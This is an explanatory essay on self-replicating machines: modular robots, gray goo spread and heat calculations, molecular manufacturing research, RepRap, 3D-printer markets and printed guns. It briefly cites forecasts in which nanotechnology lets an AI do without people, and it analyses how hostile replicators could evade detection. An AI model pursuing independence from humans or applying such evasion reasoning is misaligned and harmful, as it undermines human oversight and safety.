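The human operator is probably the easiest of these limits to remove. Zhang and colleagues are working on sensors and software to replace theirs, and AI systems may well take over the steering soon. The robots could then copy themselves unattended, but their supply of modules would not increase.

The researchers see little danger. *Machine Copy*, in Science News Explores, describes the Cornell team's robots as "far from being nightmarish" and useful for exploring space or clearing minefields. Joshua Bongard, a leader of the xenobot work, said in a University of Vermont announcement that xenobots stay in the laboratory, are easy to destroy and have passed ethical review, and that pandemics and climate change worry him more. He also thinks scientists have a duty to learn how to control replication. Kriegman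 added that it is very hard to keep the system reproducing. The experiments support their assessments, even though people who build such machines have reasons to play down the risk.

In the longer term, Wyder and colleagues expect there to be more robots than human engineers can maintain, and they want a "self-sustaining robot ecology" in which robots repair themselves and reuse one another's parts. They also hope to build robots from millions of microscopic modules. If companies ever sold compatible modules by the billion, a robot could multiply by taking them from other machines, much as a computer virus spreads through existing computers. Its numbers could then grow quickly until the modules ran out. Wyder and colleagues think cheap mass production will come only after someone shows that modular robots can make a profit, so manufacturers would have time to build in protection, such as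 modules that cannot join a robot without their owner's permission.

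## Nanoscale replicators and the gray goo calculation

Laboratory robots stop copying themselves when they run out of modules. A machine that used molecules as its parts would have a far larger supply, because air, soil and living things are full of them. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, popularised the idea of such machines in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He described a molecular assembler, a hypothetical nanoscale machine that would build structures by placing molecules one at a time. Its arm would hold each reactive molecule against a chosen spot until a chemical bond formed. With suitable instructions, an assembler could build another assembler.

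Drexler imagined an assembler in a bottle of chemicals, copying itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours the bottle would hold more than 68 billion assemblers. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth if the chemicals didn't run out long before then. He was worried about assemblers that could survive outside the bottle, and warned that tough artificial "bacteria", able to eat almost anything, could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He called this the gray goo problem.

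The idea reached a wide audience in April 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote about it in *Wired* magazine. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), from the same spring, was the first systematic attempt to calculate how fast such machines could spread. Freitas, who had helped design NASA's lunar factory, prefers the term "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the world's living things.

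### Two hours without limits

The smallest machine that Freitas thinks could copy itself has about 70 million atoms and would weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, about as much as the smallest living cell. It has two of Drexler's arms, with 4 million atoms each, and a simple computer. An arm could place about a million molecules a second. Freitas puts the shortest reasonable copying time at 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria.

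Gray goo would feed on living things because they supply both carbon and fuel. Organisms are about 23 percent carbon by weight, while rock is about 0.03 percent carbon and contains very little usable energy. Freitas estimates the world's biomass at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. The carbon in it could make about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators, which he assumes would be mostly diamond-like material.

If nothing slows the growth, the mass of replicators after time t is

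M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass and τ is the copying time. One replicator has to multiply its mass by about 7 × 10³² to use up the carbon. The natural logarithm of that number is about 76, so the process takes 76 copying times, or 7,600 seconds. That is a little over two hours.

The formula applies only if every finished component starts work at once, as in the most optimistic projection for the NASA factory. If the replicators instead simply double every 100 seconds, they need 109 doublings, which take about three hours. After 60 doublings, or 100 minutes, they would together weigh about two kilograms.

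Freitas also considers a copying time of one second, which would reduce the two hours to 76 seconds. He thinks this is probably unachievable, because arms moving that fast would run hot and make more mistakes.

### Distance, scarce elements and fuel

Replicators also have to reach their food. If someone releases them at N evenly spaced sites, the time they need to cover the Earth is at least

t = √(A/N) / v

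where A is the area of the Earth's surface and v is the speed at which they travel. Drifting on the wind at ten metres a second, replicators from a single site would need nearly a month. With 10,000 sites the time falls to six hours, and with a million it falls to 40 minutes. Freitas concludes that distance alone would not prevent a rapid conversion. It does make an accident much less dangerous than an attack, since a leak from one laboratory would have only one site.

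A shortage of a single element could slow copying, as it could in the NASA factory. Designs for nanoscale machine parts contain up to 8 percent sulphur, while living things contain about 0.2 percent. A replicator built to such a design would have to process about 41 times its own weight in biomass to get enough sulphur. If copying took 41 times as long, the two hours would become three and a half days. A careful designer might avoid some of this delay by choosing other materials, so the sulphur shortage is a weak safeguard against someone who wants to cause harm.

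Fuel and oxygen would be plentiful. The plants and animals on an average square metre of land hold about ten times as much chemical energy as the sunlight that reaches it in a day, and burning all the world's biomass would use only about 0.5 percent of the oxygen in the air. Diamond stores more energy than wood, so replicators made of it would have to burn some of the biomass to build with the rest, and part of the carbon would escape as carbon dioxide.

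### Why speed produces heat

The tightest limit in Freitas's analysis is waste heat. Drexler had estimated that molecular manufacturing would release about 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram of product, unless its designers made a special effort to save energy. That is roughly the energy in three litres of petrol.

The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Freitas concentrates on the last doubling, when the replicators make half of their final number and release the most heat. For the average surface temperature to stay at or below T, in kelvin, this doubling must take at least

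t = E / (2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

seconds, where E is the heat released in joules. The first term below the line is the power that the Earth radiates, and the second is the power it receives from the Sun.

With no replicators, the formula gives 281 kelvin, or 8°C. At 285 kelvin, four degrees warmer, the Earth radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives. Freitas takes E to be 100 megajoules per kilogram of biomass, or 5 × 10²³ joules in total. Dividing this by 10¹⁶ watts gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

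The table gives his minimum times for the last doubling at three temperatures and three levels of waste heat.

| Average surface temperature | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

The right-hand column uses the lowest figure that Drexler thought possible in theory. Freitas knew of no design that came close to it.

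The replicators could start by copying themselves every 100 seconds and slow down only when their combined heat reached the limit. After that, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. If the limit were the heat that would warm the Earth to 27°C, they would reach it at a total mass of 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms, only 0.001 percent of the world's biomass. The 17 or so further doublings needed to equal that biomass would take about seven months.

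Freitas's main conclusion from this trade-off is that faster replicators would be easier to detect, because they would release the same heat in less time and warm their surroundings more. He treats about four degrees of warming as near the threshold at which climate scientists would notice immediately. Replicators that stayed well below that threshold would need many years to finish and would have to compete with regrowth. Freitas estimates that plants could replace between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's biomass each year, so replicators that consumed it more slowly than that would make no progress.

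The 20-month estimate is open to question because it assumes about five times as much heat as burning the entire biosphere would release, which Freitas puts at about 10²³ joules. Replicators living on biomass could not release more energy than it contains, and sunlight cannot explain the difference because the formula already includes it. With 10²³ joules, the last doubling would take about four months at the same temperature.

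### Finney's and McCluskey's replies

Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to an internet mailing list, welcomed the numbers but called the 20-month scenario absurd. In that scenario, replicators limit the heat they produce to avoid detection. Finney argued that people would notice the loss of New York regardless of the temperature, and that keeping the Earth cool would serve no purpose once the replicators were discovered.

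Finney, a cryptographer, also thought 100 megajoules per kilogram was too high a figure for the attackers' technology. Green plants release about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they take up. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. The defence Freitas described would use 10²¹ tiny robots to inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney thought it inconsistent to assume that defenders would have such advanced machines while attackers' replicators would be less efficient than green plants.

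Finney's second message, sent the next day, dealt with detection. Robert Bradbury, who had brought the paper to the list, had argued that infrared telescopes pointed at the Earth could find even small hot spots. Finney replied that there might be no hot spots if someone had scattered the replicators over the whole planet before they began to multiply. The Earth would not warm by four degrees until they had converted about 0.0001 percent of its biomass. By his estimate, their heat output would then have to rise only about 70-fold to bring the surface to the boiling point of water, which would take six or seven doublings, or about ten minutes.

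Ten minutes is too short, because Finney assumes the Earth reaches each new temperature immediately. Freitas's figure for the heat capacity of the atmosphere implies that the air would take nearly four hours to warm by one degree, even at the highest heat output in Finney's scenario. But Freitas expects most of the heat to stay in the replicators and the plants they eat, which could reach boiling point in an hour or two. That would still leave hardly any time to organise a defence, so Finney's objection holds.

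McCluskey (2000), writing to another mailing list, questioned whether the replicators would need to produce so much heat, since they only have to disable living things. They might turn a tenth of the local biomass into copies and store the rest, which would let the destruction spread about ten times faster than Freitas's heat limit suggests. He argued that a proper limit would be based on the least energy needed to build a replicator and kill with it. Nobody has calculated that energy, but it must be far less than full conversion would take, since an animal dies long before all of it has been digested.

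Freitas had partly anticipated this. He describes malicious replicators that multiply in secret, then stop copying themselves and only destroy. He argues that defenders have three advantages while the replicators are multiplying: they can prepare in advance, they do not have to copy themselves, and breaking a machine takes less effort than building one. He thinks only preparation remains fully effective once the destruction begins.

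One of Freitas's own scenarios also gives very little warning. "Gray dust" would float in the air, run on sunlight and build copies of itself from the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen around it. If the time needed to spread is ignored, the dust could grow from one machine to block all sunlight in two days. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect it when it blocked about 1 percent, only three and a half hours before it blocked the rest. Freitas hopes that sensitive dust monitors would detect it much earlier. He also notes that the dust would stop growing exponentially once it shaded itself, and he proposes sweeping it up with nets carried by defensive nanorobots.

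Those nanorobots do not exist either. McCluskey objected that Freitas made detection seem like the hardest part of the problem, although early detection of epidemics, wildfires and invasions has often failed to prevent serious harm. Freitas's calculation is useful as a limit on how fast replicators could turn the living world into copies of themselves, but it gives much less reassurance about how fast they could kill or whether anyone could stop them.

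Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves, satellites to watch the Earth's surface for unexplained warmth, and a long-term research programme on defences.

### Whether assemblers are possible

All of this assumes that someone could build an assembler. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, thought it was physically impossible. *Drexler Smalley Debate*, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, traces the dispute to an article he had written two years earlier. His first objection was the "fat fingers" problem. Controlling a chemical reaction means controlling many atoms at once, and the assembler's fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too big for enough of them to fit. His second was the "sticky fingers" problem, that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and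 not come off in the right place.

In an open letter published by the Foresight Institute, which he had founded, Drexler replied that his assemblers "neither have nor need" such fingers. He proposed to position whole reactive molecules, which would then react through ordinary chemistry. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in living cells, already carry out precise chemistry without gripping every atom.

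According to the Foresight Institute, whose account is partisan, Smalley then accepted that an assembler could use something like enzymes or ribosomes. He still did not accept Drexler's larger claim. He argued that enzymes need water, which would rule out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make. Drexler answered that his machines would need no liquid because mechanical arms and conveyors would bring the molecules together.

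The New Atlantis (2004), an American magazine, judged that no one had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. This seems fair, within limits. Bacteria copy themselves from simple chemicals, so no law of physics forbids a microscopic object from doing so. But this does not show that a dry machine made of diamond could do it, and at the time nobody had built even a small structure by Drexler's method.

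### Atomically precise manufacturing in 2026

Chemists can now do the first steps. The most direct work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose research team includes Freitas and his co-author Ralph Merkle. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company fund the work.

The company uses a modified scanning tunnelling microscope. An ordinary one moves a sharp tip over a flat surface and senses individual atoms through a tiny electric current. In the company's version, a flat silicon chip moves above tall molecules that stand on a surface and serve as the tips. Each molecule can both image the chip and deliver atoms to it, so the researchers call it a molecular tool.

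In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used these tools to attach carbon atoms to the chip two at a time. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip with pulses of voltage, which left a reactive spot. They then removed an iodine atom that capped the carbon pair on the tool. With the voltage off, they lowered the chip towards the tool in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, taking a picture after each step. The carbon bonded to the silicon, and when they pulled the chip away, the carbon pair broke off the tool and stayed on the chip.

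The team placed nine pairs, or 18 atoms, in the shape of an X. It also added a second pair on top of the first to make a four-carbon chain, which nobody had reported before. The first placement worked in 184 of 197 attempts. The yields for the four steps needed to build two such chains side by side ranged from 84 to 97 percent, so all four would succeed in about 70 percent of attempts.

The same company has also removed atoms. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, began with a tool that sometimes left carbon on bare silicon and sometimes removed a silicon atom. They redesigned it, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon, and the new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. A hundred of these were at 77 kelvin, which liquid nitrogen can provide, while the carbon placements needed 4 kelvin. The team cut patterns by removing about ten atoms in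 sequence, and sometimes picked up stray atoms as a simple form of error correction.

These results answer part of Smalley's objection by showing that a molecule held in the right place can form the intended bond and release its load, at least for carbon pairs on cold silicon. But the system is far from an assembler. Like the laboratory robots, it makes none of its own parts. The tool molecules come from conventional chemistry, each one delivers a single pair, and the work takes place in a very high vacuum.

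Accuracy is another obstacle. Building Freitas's smallest replicator two atoms at a time would take 35 million operations. To have an even chance of making no mistakes, the builder could fail only about once in 50 million operations. A practical machine would tolerate some errors and correct others, but the current failure rate of several percent is far too high.

Other laboratories are taking different approaches. In August 2026 the Israeli news site ynet reported that researchers at MIT had rearranged about 40,000 atoms inside a crystal. The following month, AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) described an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that moves individual molecules. AI could speed up this work considerably, since much of it involves repeating delicate movements and interpreting images. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura,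 2026) still describes a factory based on molecular machines as a long-term goal.

### Factories without free-living replicators

By 2004 Drexler thought gray goo had become a distraction. He and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that useful molecular manufacturing did not need replicators that could survive on their own. Drexler (2004) summarised the argument in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, writing that other systems would be simpler and more efficient.

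A free-living replicator needs several capabilities that a builder in a factory does not. Freitas and Merkle quote a list of five from Phoenix's organisation: the replicator must move around, protect itself with a shell, hold a complete set of plans and a computer to read them, break down random chemicals into usable ones, and build new machines from the results. In a factory, only the last of these has to happen at the nanoscale. People can supply purified chemicals, electricity and instructions to tiny builders that are fixed in place and would stop working if they came loose.

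An accident is therefore very unlikely, because nobody would build the other four capabilities by mistake. Mutation is also a small risk, because a designer could add error checks to the instructions so that a damaged copy would not run, a safeguard that bacteria lack. Making gray goo would have to be a deliberate and difficult project, though Drexler accepted that the laws of physics allow it.

Some writers on AI risk go further and argue that gray goo would need advanced AI. A replicator loose in the world would have to find materials, cope with shortages and overcome people trying to destroy it. If that takes intelligence, the main danger comes from the intelligence, and making AI safe is the way to prevent gray goo.

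The argument is much weaker for a replicator that only has to spread faster than people can respond than for one that has to defeat an active human defence. Viruses and bacteria cause epidemics without any intelligence, and a computer virus can spread by repeating a few fixed commands. Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk might come from simple replicators that ate a single uniform material, such as the rubber in tyres or the tar in roads. AI could still be important in designing the machines. Some forecasts also treat nanotechnology as the last stage of an industrial explosion, or as a way for an AI to do without people.

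### The desktop nanofactory

Drexler imagined a factory that could fit on a desk. Specialised molecular machines would make small parts, and conveyors would carry them to larger machines that joined them into finished products. Such a nanofactory would combine desktop manufacturing with self-replication, because it could make another nanofactory.

Drexler estimated that a molecular manufacturing system could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. If it released 100 megajoules of waste heat per kilogram of product, a one-kilogram factory working at that speed would need at least 100 kilowatts, several times what an ordinary house connection can carry. On 10 kilowatts, a copy would take nearly three hours. If every new factory had its own 10-kilowatt supply, one factory could become 1,024 in a little more than a day, and together they would draw about 10 megawatts.

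A nanofactory could make its own computers, so cutting off the supply of chips would not stop it. It would still need electricity, cooling and suitable chemicals, and each would offer a way to limit it. Another possible safeguard is what Freitas calls the broadcast architecture, in which the machines would store no instructions and would act only on signals from a central computer. Copying would stop when the signals stopped. This depends on who controls the computer, and someone who could build a nanofactory without the safeguard might do so.

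Phoenix and Drexler considered deliberate misuse a greater danger than runaway copying. A nanofactory could produce powerful weapons in enormous numbers even if the weapons could not copy themselves. Phoenix feared that countries with nanofactories would enter an unstable arms race that could end in a devastating war. Limits on chemicals and electricity might restrain a private owner, but they would do little to restrain a government that controlled the supply of both.

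## RepRap, the printer that prints its own parts

The RepRap, short for "replicating rapid prototyper", is a 3D printer designed to help make another RepRap. Thousands of people have owned one, whereas nobody has built a nanofactory. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath in England, published the idea in 2004 and started the project the following year with £20,000 of public money.

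Bowyer hoped that the printers would spread by copying themselves. In *Wealth Without Money* (2004), he imagined a factory machine that moulds 10,000 combs an hour and a printer that makes one comb and one copy of itself a day. After 18 days the printers would be making more combs than the factory machine, and after about a month there would be a printer for everyone on Earth. In a conference speech, *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper* (2006), he admitted that growth would run into resource limits well before then.

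Bowyer also argued that no company would gain by selling such a machine, so he gave the designs away. A customer who paid €1,000 for one could sell copies for €900, the next owners could charge €800, and the price would keep falling until it reached the cost of the materials.

### How it works

A RepRap makes objects out of plastic filament. One motor pushes the filament into a hot metal nozzle, which melts it and lays it down in a line about half a millimetre wide. Other motors move the nozzle and the platform so that the lines fill in the shape of one thin layer. The machine then prints the next layer on top, and the hot plastic fuses to the layer below. Software plans the path in advance by slicing a digital model of the object into horizontal layers.

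*RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) explains that the team chose this method partly because it needs very little force. A metal-cutting machine needs a heavy cast base to keep it steady, while a printer can have a light frame made partly of plastic. The team rejected printing methods that use lasers or inkjet heads because a RepRap probably could not make either.

The first model, Darwin, was roughly a half-metre cube of steel rods held together by printed parts. It could print its corner pieces and much of the mechanism that feeds the filament. The motors, electronics, belts, rods, screws, power supply and filament had to come from elsewhere, as did the nozzle and heater, which would melt if they were made of printed plastic. The team called the parts it couldn't print "vitamins" and chose ones that people could buy cheaply almost anywhere.

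In May 2008 the team assembled a second Darwin from plastic parts that the first had printed. The new machine first printed a belt tensioner for itself, which took 20 minutes. Jones and colleagues report that the copy worked as well as the first. People measured the machine with callipers and turned its adjusting screws to stop errors building up from one generation to the next.

### How much of itself it makes

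The answer depends on the method of counting.

| Machine | Measure | Share that it prints |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin | Number of parts | 13% |
| Darwin | Number of parts, without nuts, bolts and washers | 48% |
| Later RepRap | Number of parts, without nuts and bolts | 70% |
| Snappy | Volume | 73% |
| Typical RepRap in 2016 | Price | About 2 to 4% |

The 70 percent figure comes from RepRap's *About* page. A hobbyist known as RevarBat designed Snappy in 2015, replacing the belts and most of the bearings with printed plastic and making the parts snap together. Printing the parts takes about 150 hours. The machine still needs motors, electronics, a glass plate to print on and one bearing.

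The higher percentages make the printers seem more independent than they are. Counting parts treats a plastic bracket as equal to a motor, so a designer could raise the percentage by splitting one bracket into two. Measuring by volume can make the bracket count for more than the motor. The parts the printers don't make, such as motors and chips, are also the hardest to make.

Price gives a better idea of how far a RepRap is from making all its own parts. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) puts a set of printed parts at $10 to $20 and a complete home-built RepRap at around $500 or less. Even price understates the gap, because making chips takes so much equipment.

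In *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, a thesis on Darwin's mechanical design, Sells (2009) expected the 48 percent to reach 67 percent soon and 94 percent later. Reaching 94 percent would need new printing heads for resin, flexible plastic and a metal alloy that conducts electricity. Sells left printing the motors, the heating element, the cable and some of the electronics to the far future.

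People also had to put every RepRap together, because it makes parts but cannot assemble them. Cornell's cubes, by contrast, can assemble a copy of themselves but need ready-made parts. Bowyer planned the RepRap this way because machines are accurate and never get tired but are clumsy, and people are good with their hands. He compared the printer to a flower that rewards bees with nectar, because its owner would help it reproduce and get useful goods in return.

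### What happened to the exponential growth

There were four RepRaps at the start of 2008. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 4,500 machines based on the design existed two and a half years later. The number had doubled about ten times, or once every three months. If each machine had copied itself once a day, as Bowyer imagined, the same growth would have taken ten days.

Printing speed explains part of the difference. Based on the figures in Jones and colleagues, printing the plastic parts for Mendel, the second model, took about 58 hours. Many of the 4,500 machines also were not copies in Bowyer's sense. Some came from companies that cut the frames with lasers, and the team could not tell how many had come from other RepRaps.

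By 2016 almost nobody was copying printers, according to Hackaday. Owners spent their time maintaining their machines and printing the things they had bought them for. As Bowyer had predicted, the price of printed parts collapsed, from about $120 a set in 2012 to as little as $10 for an imported set four years later. At that price, few people thought it was worth running their own printer for hours to make a set.

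Hackaday's evidence is mostly personal experience, since its writer knew of no good survey. One reader replied that he had built about a dozen printers from parts he had printed, but that he too had found that falling prices made it uneconomic to build more.

Designers then stopped trying to print as many of the parts as possible, because aluminium frames were stiffer and easier to set up, and Chinese factories sold them cheaply. The project's designs and software kept spreading. In a 2025 interview with the Czech printer maker Prusa Research, Bowyer said that many commercial printers were based on the project's work and that he considered the project finished.

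Prusa is probably the closest surviving example of his idea. The company prints plastic parts for its printers on a large group of its own machines, according to the blog XYZdims, but it also employs more than 1,000 people. It ships about 10,000 printers a month, according to DesignWanted's *How to make 3D printing more accessible*, so it is a small manufacturer by current standards.

### Five million printers a year

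China exported 5.03 million 3D printers in 2025, up from about 535,000 in 2017, according to *China's 5 Million-Printer Export Year Signals Desktop AM at Scale*, an article based on customs data. Most were desktop models that print in plastic. Nearly 2 million went to the United States and almost 1 million to Germany. World sales are probably somewhat higher, because these figures exclude printers sold inside China.

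At that rate, China exports as many printers every eight hours as the RepRap project counted in 2010. Its yearly exports have doubled about every two and a half years since 2017. This growth is also exponential, but it comes from factories adding capacity to meet demand and would stop if customers lost interest.

Sales are still rising. *国产消费级3D打印，拿下全球9成份额* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reports exports of 3.62 million printers in the first half of 2026 and a forecast of 8 million for the whole year. Chinese companies shipped more than 90 percent of printers costing under $2,500 in 2025, according to the market research firm CONTEXT's *Quarterly Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Rebound Amid Continued Record-Breaking Entry-Level Growth* (2026). Bambu Lab, based in Shenzhen, had 37 percent of the market. Its rival Creality sold 742,000 printers that year at an average of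 about $349, according to KrASIA's *Creality’s Hong Kong listing bid lays bare its retreat*.

*年产量300万台，拓竹要“通吃”3D打印市场？* (止戈见闻, 2026) reports that Bambu Lab is planning a plant that could make 3 million printers a year. That is one every ten or eleven seconds, day and night. A printer that takes days to make just the plastic parts of a copy cannot compete with such a factory as long as both have to buy the same motors and chips.

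Bowyer had not expected companies to do so well from a machine that anyone could copy. They succeeded by making printers that were cheaper and easier to use than home-made copies, and some no longer share their designs. According to Make:'s *Why is Open Source Hardware Not Working for 3D Printers?*, Josef Průša, the founder of Prusa Research, said in 2025 that Chinese patents were killing open designs in 3D printing. He competes with the companies he was criticising, but the move away from open designs is bad for Bowyer's plan, which relied on owners being free to copy and improve the machines.

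Because production is concentrated, governments could change the software in most new printers by regulating a few companies, which matters for laws on printed guns. Changing the millions of printers that people already own would be much harder. Governments outside China would also struggle to stop production by withholding parts, because Chinese suppliers make nearly all the structural parts of consumer printers and most of the main control chips, an industry insider told 财联社.

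Many printers now run in "print farms", which make goods in bulk. China has several thousand farms with about 300,000 printers in total, and the largest known operator has 15,000. Even at Mendel's speed, 15,000 printers could make the plastic parts for about 6,000 more printers a day. The operator would also need thousands of motors and circuit boards a day to finish them.

### What a desktop printer can make in 2026

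Desktop printers have become much faster and easier to use. Bambu Lab's machines can move the nozzle at up to 500 millimetres a second, about ten times Darwin's usual speed, and they adjust themselves. The company's smallest model has sold in China for as little as 901 yuan, or about $130.

The usual materials are PLA, a plastic made from plants, and PETG, a relative of the plastic in drinks bottles. Some printers can also print nylon and other tougher plastics. People print toys, flowerpots, shoes, tools and replacement parts. A film crew used Bambu Lab printers to make parts that appeared on screen in *Superman*, and a racing team printed parts for a working drone.

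Plastic still has limits. PLA softens at about 60°C, and printed objects tend to split between layers. A part that must fit to within a few hundredths of a millimetre usually needs machining. Springs and cutting tools need heat-treated metal. Batteries, magnets and the filament depend on chemical processing. Bowyer suggested that people could grow maize and turn its starch into PLA at home, but Jones and colleagues note that one step requires drying lactic acid to less than one part water in 10 million.

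Other small tools can fill some of these gaps. Computer-controlled mills cut metal, and a Hackaday reader printed parts for a similar machine. Ordering the part is often easier. JLC, a Chinese circuit-board maker, has 1,355 printers and offers more than 30 materials, including metals. Ordering gives a small workshop access to industrial equipment, but it also lets another company see the design.

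### Metal, electronics and AI-generated designs

Metal printing has advanced mainly in factories. CONTEXT's *Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge* (2026) reports strong demand for machines that fuse metal powder, including to make titanium phone hinges, but it classes industrial models as those costing more than $100,000. CONTEXT's *Sustained increase in entry-level 3D printer shipments* notes that Desktop Metal, an American company that tried to make metal printing practical in an office, has gone bankrupt.

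Ordinary printers can use filament filled with metal powder, but a furnace is then needed to remove the plastic and fuse the metal, which shrinks the part. Experimenters have also printed steel with a welder fitted to a RepRap-style frame. Both methods can produce useful parts, but surfaces that need a close fit generally have to be machined afterwards.

Printed electronics have made less difference to self-copying. In 2009 a RepRap made simple circuit boards by laying down solder as well as plastic. This method can produce the wiring but not the chips, and the project's website describes printed transistors as a later goal. Few hobbyists have much reason to pursue printed electronics, because factories now make single circuit boards cheaply to order.

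AI has made more difference to design. Most printer owners have never learned to model parts in 3D, so they download designs instead. MakerWorld, Bambu Lab's website for designs, has nearly 3 million models and gains almost 100,000 a month. Creality now offers AI tools that help people create models, and ChiTu Systems, a supplier to the industry, expects such tools to bring in more new users. Language models can also design parts by writing code for programs such as OpenSCAD, which turn the code into 3D shapes.

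A part that looks right on screen may be too weak or fit badly, so somebody has to print it, test it and correct the design. An AI system connected to cameras and a print farm could do much of this, with people or robots removing the finished parts.

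## 3D-printed guns and the laws that target printers

Anyone with an internet connection has been able to download the design of a working gun since 2013, so there is now more than a decade of evidence on the effects of sharing such designs. That year, somebody in the United States fired the first gun made of printed plastic, a single-shot pistol. Politicians called for bans on such guns and for controls on printing itself (Walther, 2014, *Printing Insecurity*). Walther thought that existing arms controls were good enough for the time being, but that governments should watch how the technology developed.

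Printed guns have since become much more reliable, and police find more of them every year, though they remain a small share of the guns used in crime. In 2026 New York and California became the first American states to pass laws aimed at the printers as well as the guns.

### From plastic pistols to hybrids

The early pistols fired one shot at a time, and some exploded. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024) divides later designs into three types. A fully printed gun is almost entirely plastic. A hybrid adds ordinary, unregulated metal parts that make it stronger and more reliable. A kit completion puts mostly factory-made gun parts into a printed frame, the body that holds the working parts together. Kit completions can perform as well as factory-made guns, and the most common hybrid comes close. Both types became practical around 2020. People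 also print small conversion devices that make an ordinary semi-automatic gun fire continuously.

Schaufelbühl and colleagues collected 186 cases from around the world. Kit completions appeared in 87, hybrids in 64 and fully printed guns in only 14.

Gun laws explain much of the difference between countries. In the United States the frame is the only part that must carry a serial number, so people print the frame and buy everything else legally. Germany and Switzerland also control other essential parts, such as the barrel, and Britain bans people from making or owning any part of a printed gun without permission. Hybrids are therefore more common in Europe and Oceania. In both cases people print what the law makes hard to buy, but they still have to get the parts they can't print, which always include ammunition.

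### What police have found

No official international database of printed guns exists, so researchers rely mainly on news stories and police announcements. Schaufelbühl and colleagues counted seizures, shootings, offers for sale and guns that owners handed in. *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism*, from a research school in Singapore, counts any report of an arrest, raid or discovery. The trade website 3DPrint.com counts arrests in its column *Daring AM*. The campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety collected figures from American police departments on guns they had recovered.

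| Source | What it counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaufelbühl and colleagues | Reported cases worldwide | 2014 to August 2023 | 186 |
| *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism* | Reported arrests, raids and discoveries worldwide | 2013 to March 2024 | 165 |
| *Daring AM* | Arrests worldwide | 2013 to mid-2024 | 342 |
| Everytown | Guns recovered in 20 US cities | 2020 and 2024 | 32 and 325 |

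The rise in the 20 cities amounts to a doubling about every 14 months, from a very low starting level. WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025) describes the full Everytown data set as nearly 350,000 guns from more than 50 cities over five years. If the 20 cities had a proportional share, they recovered about 28,000 guns a year, and printed guns made up little more than 1 percent of them in 2024.

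Part of the increase may also come from better reporting. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found fewer than ten cases a year until 2020 and a sharp rise from 2021, when police also began to publicise such cases more often. Arrests may have levelled off since, as 3DPrint.com counted a record 142 in 2023 and 64 in roughly the first half of 2024.

Most seizures are small. Police found a single printed gun in about a third of the cases that Schaufelbühl and colleagues studied, and fewer than ten cases involved more than ten printed guns. Workshops also exist, including one in the Netherlands with nine printers. Creality made 58 of the 106 printers in the cases, and most of the identified models cost less than €600.

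There is much less evidence of use. Somebody fired a gun with printed parts in only eight of the 186 cases, six of them in the United States, and those eight include accidents and shots that hurt nobody. Two of the eight involved conventional guns with printed conversion devices. Schaufelbühl and colleagues suggest that the police may not publish the more serious cases, or that people may rarely fire these guns. None of the four counts totals the deaths.

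The best-known killing linked to a printed gun is that of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York in 2024. Police say the killer probably used one, according to *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (Lieb, 2026). Printed guns may also reach criminals through dealers. States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* reports that police have connected one alleged New York dealer in homemade guns to at least eight shootings in New Jersey.

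The 2019 shooting in Halle, Germany, is another famous but mistaken example of an attack with printed guns. A gunman killed two people there after failing to break into a synagogue, and early news stories said his guns were partly printed. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found that this was untrue and that the news outlets later revised their reports.

Political extremists have shown a good deal of interest in 3D-printed weapons. *Printing Terror*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, examines 35 incidents involving right-wing extremists around the world. Jihadists are newer to the technology. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, describes two cases from autumn 2025 of jihadists trying to use 3D printing, including a planned attack that Belgian authorities stopped in October. It judges that printed weapons are still a supplement or an experiment for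 jihadist groups.

### Printed guns and kit guns

The much larger numbers that often appear in arguments about printed guns are usually counts of all ghost guns, which are privately made firearms without serial numbers. These include both printed guns and guns assembled from kits of nearly finished parts that the buyer completes at home.

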